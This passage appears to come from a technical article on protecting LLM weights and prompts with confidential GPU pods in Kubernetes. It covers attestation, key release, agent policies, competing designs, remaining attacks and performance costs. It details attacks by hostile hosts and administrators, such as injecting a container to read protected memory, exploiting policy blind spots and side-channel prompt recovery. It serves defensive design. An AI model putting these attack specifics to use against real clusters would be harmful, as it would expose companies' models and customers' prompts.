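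The first production release of NVIDIA's design for protected GPU pods came out in May 2026. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the design's restrictions. All GPUs on a host must be in confidential mode, which does not support MIG or virtual GPUs. A pod gets either one whole GPU or every GPU in the machine, so a model that needs two GPUs takes all eight on an eight-GPU host. Production use requires a licence, and Red Hat offers its own support for confidential GPUs only as a preview. NVIDIA also requires the software to run directly on the physical host, which rules out most rented virtual machines as nodes.

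### How a pod gets the key to the weights

Confidential Containers, a CNCF project, runs each pod in its own confidential virtual machine and uses Kata Containers to start it. Beforehand, the company encrypts the weights, puts them in ordinary storage and gives the key to a key service that the cluster's administrators do not control. The project's own key service is called Trustee.

The company also writes a short configuration called initdata. It contains the key service's address, the rules for acceptable images and the commands that the virtual machine may accept from the host. The pod specification carries it as an annotation. The launch then goes as follows:

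1. An engineer submits the pod with a runtime class for confidential virtual machines. The scheduler, which the company does not trust, picks a node.
2. The kubelet has the container runtime start Kata, which launches a confidential virtual machine. Kata passes a hash of the initdata to the processor, which includes it in its signed reports.
3. The processor measures the software loaded into the virtual machine.
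4. A program inside compares the initdata it received with the hash and stops if they differ.
5. An attestation agent inside collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the key service. The reports include a fresh random number from the key service, so nobody can reuse old ones.
6. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers, and that the measurement, firmware versions and initdata are ones the company approved.
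7. The key service releases the keys. The virtual machine downloads the container image, checks its signature, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them onto the GPU.

An administrator can interfere with the first two steps but gains little from it. If the pod lands on a machine without the right hardware, it cannot produce a valid report. If the administrator removes the runtime class, the server starts as an ordinary pod. If the administrator edits the initdata, its hash no longer matches an approved one. In all three cases the server does not get the key, and the weights stay encrypted.

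The result depends on how the company configures the key service. Red Hat's version of Trustee has two profiles. The permissive one, meant for development, grants every request for a key. If the company left that profile on, an ordinary pod that could reach the service might get the key to the weights.

Administrators can read ordinary Secrets, so a pod in this design uses a sealed secret, which contains only a reference. The virtual machine exchanges the reference for the real value after attestation. The node normally formats and mounts volumes and can read their contents. Red Hat's version instead hands the raw disk to the virtual machine, which encrypts and decrypts the data itself. The node can still see the password for a private image registry, so a company that packages its weights as an image has to encrypt the image. Red Hat's container runtime did not yet support encrypted images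 in June 2026.

### Protecting prompts on the way in

If a gateway on an ordinary node decrypts customers' connections, that node's superuser can read the prompts, even without access to the server's memory. The connections therefore have to end inside the confidential virtual machine, and the key service should release the private key for the server's certificate only after that machine passes attestation.

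The administrator could also start a second, ordinary server and point the Service at it. That server has no access to the genuine certificate's private key, but someone who controls the company's domain name or incoming traffic may be able to obtain a new certificate from a public authority. A customer's program can detect the substitution only if it checks the attestation report and confirms that it covers the certificate's key, which ordinary web browsers do not do.

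### Orders from the host

A protected pod contains the Kata agent, a program that starts and manages the pod's containers on instructions from the host. This is safe in an ordinary Kata sandbox, where the host is trusted. But in a confidential virtual machine the host is the potential attacker, and memory encryption provides little protection if the agent follows the host's instructions.

Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing Shifted Moats*, examined this mismatch in Confidential Containers. The researchers, from IBM and Red Hat, classified the agent's 38 commands by what a hostile host could do with them. Nine could leak information and thirteen could tamper with the running programs. Four commands are in both groups, so 18 were dangerous in total. The team then took the position of an attacker who controls the host and ran five experiments on a server with Intel TDX:

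| Command sent to the agent | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Start another container in the victim's pod | The new container read the victim's memory in plain text and sent it to the host, in about a second |
| Report runtime metrics | The host received details of processes, memory and network use |
| Pause, resume or remove a container | The agent obeyed, while the host's own records could go out of date |
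| Set the clock to 1970 | New encrypted connections failed because the certificates were not yet valid |
| Copy a file into the virtual machine | A container's read-only root filesystem setting changed to writable |

In the first experiment, the team recovered a secret that it had planted in the victim's memory. The processor's encryption worked correctly throughout. The agent had legitimate access to the pod and executed the host's commands, so attestation at launch would not have revealed a problem.

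Valdez and colleagues proposed splitting control of the agent. The host would keep the commands for creating and destroying virtual machines and managing their network and storage. The workload's owner would send all sensitive commands over a separate encrypted connection, set up with credentials from the key service. In their tests, management commands typically took 19 milliseconds instead of 3, but the delay does not slow the programs in the containers.

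### What changed after the 2024 paper

The project's main defence is a policy inside the virtual machine that lists the commands the agent may accept. When the paper appeared, owners could already block individual commands, and Microsoft's Azure supported detailed policies covering command parameters. The researchers warned that blocking a few commands would not stop every attack and could make containers hard to manage.

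By December 2024, the project's own *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) described the policy as the protection for this interface. Kata Containers has built its virtual machine image with support for agent policies by default since version 3.5.0. In OpenShift sandboxed containers 1.11, Red Hat made a restrictive policy the default, which blocks administrators from running commands in protected pods. Administrators can still turn on a debug mode by adding a pod annotation, so the key service has to refuse keys to any pod whose measured policy allows debugging.

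Contrast, software from the German company Edgeless Systems, generates detailed policies automatically. Its command-line tool reads the pod specifications and records each container's image digest, command, arguments and environment variables. It puts the policy in the initdata, so the processor's report covers it. A central service called the Coordinator issues certificates only to pods whose initdata hash is on the owner's list.

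Edgeless Systems' *Policies* states that the agent then rejects changed commands, unexpected environment variables and attempts to run extra programs in a container. The admission policy for `models` still allowed the thief to start the company's own vLLM image with a different command and copy the weights. With a Contrast policy, the agent would refuse that command even if the thief were a cluster administrator.

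The same documentation lists three blind spots. For a vLLM server, an administrator might exploit them like this:

| Blind spot | Possible use against a vLLM pod |
| --- | --- |
| Containers can start in any order, or not at all | Leave out a container that checks the weights before vLLM starts |
| Environment variables can be missing | Remove the variable that holds vLLM's API key, so the server starts without one |
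| Volumes other than a container's root filesystem have no integrity check | Replace a mounted configuration file or an unencrypted weights file |

The company can cover much of this by moving the checks into the vLLM container's start-up script, which the host cannot skip because the policy fixes the image and the command. The script can compare the weights with signed hashes and exit without starting vLLM if the API key is missing.

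Anyone with permission to get or list pods can read the policy, which may contain the Secrets' values if the tool built it from a specification that fills environment variables from Secrets. The company also has to generate policies on a machine it trusts, because someone who alters a policy there can approve their own commands.

### Three places to draw the boundary

Confidential Containers protects each pod separately and treats the control plane as untrusted, so it can work with a managed cluster. Two other designs place the trust boundary elsewhere.

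Constellation, also from Edgeless Systems, runs a whole cluster, including the control plane, in confidential virtual machines. This hides the API server's data and etcd from the cloud provider. Valdez and colleagues point out that the user then has to run the cluster and cannot use a managed service. The API still works as usual, so anyone with cluster-admin rights can open a shell in the model server. Constellation therefore suits a company that trusts its own administrators but not its cloud provider.

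*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a third design, which keeps the control plane outside the boundary and lets the company choose what to enclose. Its authors work for Confidential.ai, which sells C8s, and the paper contains no independent security test. By default, C8s puts each pod in its own confidential virtual machine, as Confidential Containers does. On managed clusters without suitable nodes, it can rent each pod's confidential virtual machine from the cloud provider.

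The alternative is to make each worker node a confidential virtual machine that runs many pods. A program on the node checks every container image against a signed list of approved digests and blocks any that are not listed, even if the control plane sends a request to run them.

Both versions rely on a certificate service that runs in a confidential virtual machine. It checks each pod's attestation report and issues a certificate, valid for hours, that the pod needs to communicate with other pods. The service also passes keys to pods. In the recommended mode, the weights' owner runs a separate service that checks the report again and encrypts the key so that only that pod can read it. Someone who took over the certificate service could therefore impersonate approved pods to other pods but could not read the key.

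Asad and colleagues argue that a compromised control plane can cause only denial of service. That is harder to accept for the node version, because the kubelet runs inside the protected machine and still takes instructions from the API server. A digest check does not stop an administrator from starting the approved vLLM image with a different command or opening a shell in a running container. The paper lists five attacks by a hostile control plane and a defence for each, but neither of these. A company considering the node version should ask how it blocks both.

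| Design | What the hardware encloses | Who can run the control plane | What stops a cluster administrator from reading the weights | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential Containers | Each pod | Anyone, including a cloud provider | Key release and the agent policy | A virtual machine and at least one whole GPU per pod |
| Constellation | Every machine in the cluster | The company itself | Nothing beyond ordinary Kubernetes controls | Running the whole cluster |
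| C8s, pod version (default) | Each pod | Anyone, including a cloud provider | Key release and rules measured with the pod | As for Confidential Containers |
| C8s, node version | Each worker node | Anyone, including a cloud provider | Key release and image checks, with the gaps described above | Pods on a node share a kernel |

The main advantage of the node version is that pods can share a GPU. Asad and colleagues list MIG as one way to share it, but NVIDIA's reference architecture does not support MIG in confidential mode, so time-slicing may be the only practical option.

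C8s also relies on a person to check the certificate service at installation and to sign the first list of approved images. The paper calls this person "the operator", although it treats the cluster's operators as untrusted. The company that owns the weights has to fill this role itself or use its own key service to check every request. Otherwise the cluster's operators could approve an image that copies the weights.

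A fourth design, dstack-capsule, tries to avoid the overhead of running one virtual machine per pod. The phone maker OPPO and the confidential-computing company Phala describe it in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026). Several pods share one Intel TDX virtual machine, but each gets its own attestation evidence, tied to a hash of its specification. A one-way switch moves the node from setup to a locked mode. Sharing the virtual machine saves memory, but a kernel flaw inside it could expose all its pods.

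### Attacks that remain

An administrator can always refuse to start the model server, stop it or cut off its network. Confidential computing does not protect availability.

Running the model server inside a protected machine does not fix flaws in the server itself. An attacker who exploits a bug in vLLM runs code inside that machine, where the weights and prompts are readable. If the server accepts weight updates from any caller on port 8000, a hostile caller can still replace the model. A customer without access to the host can also time answers to learn what is in the KV cache.

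The administrator can still observe the pod from outside. In the conference talk *If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, NVIDIA engineer Kaiser (2026) points out that a protected pod's specification, network traffic, storage access patterns and resource use remain visible to the cluster. Even when traffic is encrypted, the timing and size of messages can show when customers are active and roughly how much they write.

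Memory encryption also does not hide which parts of memory a program uses, or when. Kaiser describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed a language model's prompt word for word from an encrypted TDX virtual machine. Another virtual machine on the same processor monitored the shared cache while the server split the prompt into tokens. The positions the server looked up in its vocabulary table revealed the words.

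Kaiser's remedy gives each tenant its own machines and control plane, which keeps other tenants off the processor. An administrator who controls the host can still run a spying program there. Protecting the prompt from that administrator would require a tokenizer whose memory accesses do not depend on the text.

Other attacks target attestation or the launch process. Kaiser lists BreakFAST, which forges SEV-SNP attestation reports using only software, and BadAML, in which the host supplies malicious hardware-description code that the guest's kernel runs as it boots. The attestation report remains valid in a BadAML attack. A key service can require a minimum firmware version, but this helps only after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

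Attackers who can touch the machine have more options:

- TEE.fail (2025) taps the connection between the processor and its DDR5 memory. According to Kaiser, about $1,000 in parts is enough to extract keys from TDX, SEV and H100 systems. Someone with a stolen attestation key could forge a report and trick the key service into releasing the weights.
- Battering RAM (2025) puts a cheap device on the memory connection that makes two addresses refer to the same place, so the processor can no longer rely on its own bookkeeping about protected memory.
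- BadRAM (2024) also makes memory addresses overlap.

C8s therefore trusts whoever owns the building and handles the hardware. In a public cloud, this is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust the provider's data-centre staff but not its system administrators. That can be reasonable, because few employees can open a server unnoticed, while many more may have a remote login.

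Physical security is a weaker assumption when a company installs its proprietary model in a customer's own data centre, another use that NVIDIA promotes. NVIDIA presents this as a way to hide the weights from the customer's administrators, but its threat model excludes most physical attacks. It advises keeping the machines in secure buildings, and here the customer controls the building. The $1,000 in parts needed for a physical attack is a small obstacle if the model is very valuable, so the company still needs contracts, inspections or its own locked hardware.

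### The effect on speed

Two 2026 studies reached different results in different settings. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared ordinary and confidential machines on Google Cloud, each with one H100. All three authors work at Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla.

| Model and load | Increase in average time to first token | Fall in total tokens per second |
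| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 21.8% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 27.8% | 17.5% |

The paper gives the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential machine's lower figure, while the table divides by the ordinary machine's. The larger model also reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity at first, then testing with real traffic.

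Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a performance loss of 1 to 3% on tuned B200 servers and 30 to 40% with standard settings. They work for the company that sells C8s, which benefits from a low figure, but they explain the difference in enough detail for others to check.

Most of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from communication, since the GPU's own calculations run at almost full speed. Each command from the CPU to the GPU took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, confidential mode made a step 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the commands into one prepared sequence, the slowdown fell to 4%. Encrypting traffic between GPUs also slows the system, so a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5%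 slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight.

An operator using an unmodified model server should therefore plan with Wang and colleagues' figures and expect 1 to 3% only with deliberate tuning. Neither study covers the time needed to start a confidential virtual machine and complete attestation. C8s puts the time to rent one from a cloud provider at tens of seconds per pod, a delay that matters less for a model that already takes minutes to load.

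### What becomes harder to operate

Engineers lose some of their usual debugging tools. An agent policy that stops administrators from opening a shell also stops the company's own engineers, unless they have a separate protected connection like the one Valdez and colleagues built. NVIDIA's profiling tools turn off GPU tracing in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data. However, if the policy allows the host to read a container's output, administrators can see any prompt that vLLM prints to its logs.

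Investigating a break-in is also harder. A memory snapshot the host takes contains only encrypted data, so the kubelet cannot preserve evidence as it might for an ordinary pod. The company would have to build an evidence-collection tool into the image beforehand and approve its use in the policy.

Admission rules that edit pods can now prevent those pods from starting. If a webhook adds a logging container or an environment variable after the company has generated its policy, the edited pod no longer matches the policy and the agent refuses to start it. CNCF suggests using Kyverno to add the runtime class and initdata automatically, and to reject malformed settings early. This is only a convenience, because Kyverno runs in the untrusted cluster. Attestation and the agent policy still decide whether the pod gets its keys. Other edits have to happen before the company generates the policy.

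Updates take extra steps for the same reason. A new vLLM image needs a new policy, and the key service has to approve the new hash before any server can use it. To avoid repeating this for every release, C8s can include the customer's public signing key in the pod's measured configuration, so that the pod accepts any image signed with the matching private key. However, old signatures stay valid, as they do for signed weights.

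Every new server also depends on the key service. If the service is down when a node fails, the replacement pod starts but cannot decrypt its weights. Running several copies of the service in different places reduces this risk. In C8s, pods that are already running can continue until their certificates expire.

The virtual machine also needs more memory because it downloads the container image into its own memory. Red Hat's default of 2 GB is too small for large images such as vLLM's. An engineer has to raise it in an annotation and set the pod's memory request to match, so that the scheduler accounts for it.

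Moving KV caches between pods may slow down the most. RDMA normally copies a cache directly between the memory of GPUs on different machines, but NVIDIA's reference architecture for protected pods does not support direct transfers between devices. The data instead has to pass through the virtual machine, and is encrypted on its way out of one GPU and again on its way into the next. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on this path for each GPU. At that rate, the 3.9 GB cache for a 12,000-token prompt takes about 0.4 seconds to leave one GPU and another 0.4 seconds to enter the next, not counting time on the network. Spreading the cache over several GPUs shortens this. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between machines, but they expect these to remain harder in confidential mode.

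AMD and Intel are developing extensions that let a virtual machine attest a device, such as a GPU or network card, and then give the device direct access to encrypted memory. Until these extensions are available across the whole path, an operator who wants to separate prefill from decode has to test whether doing so still saves more time than encrypting the cache takes.
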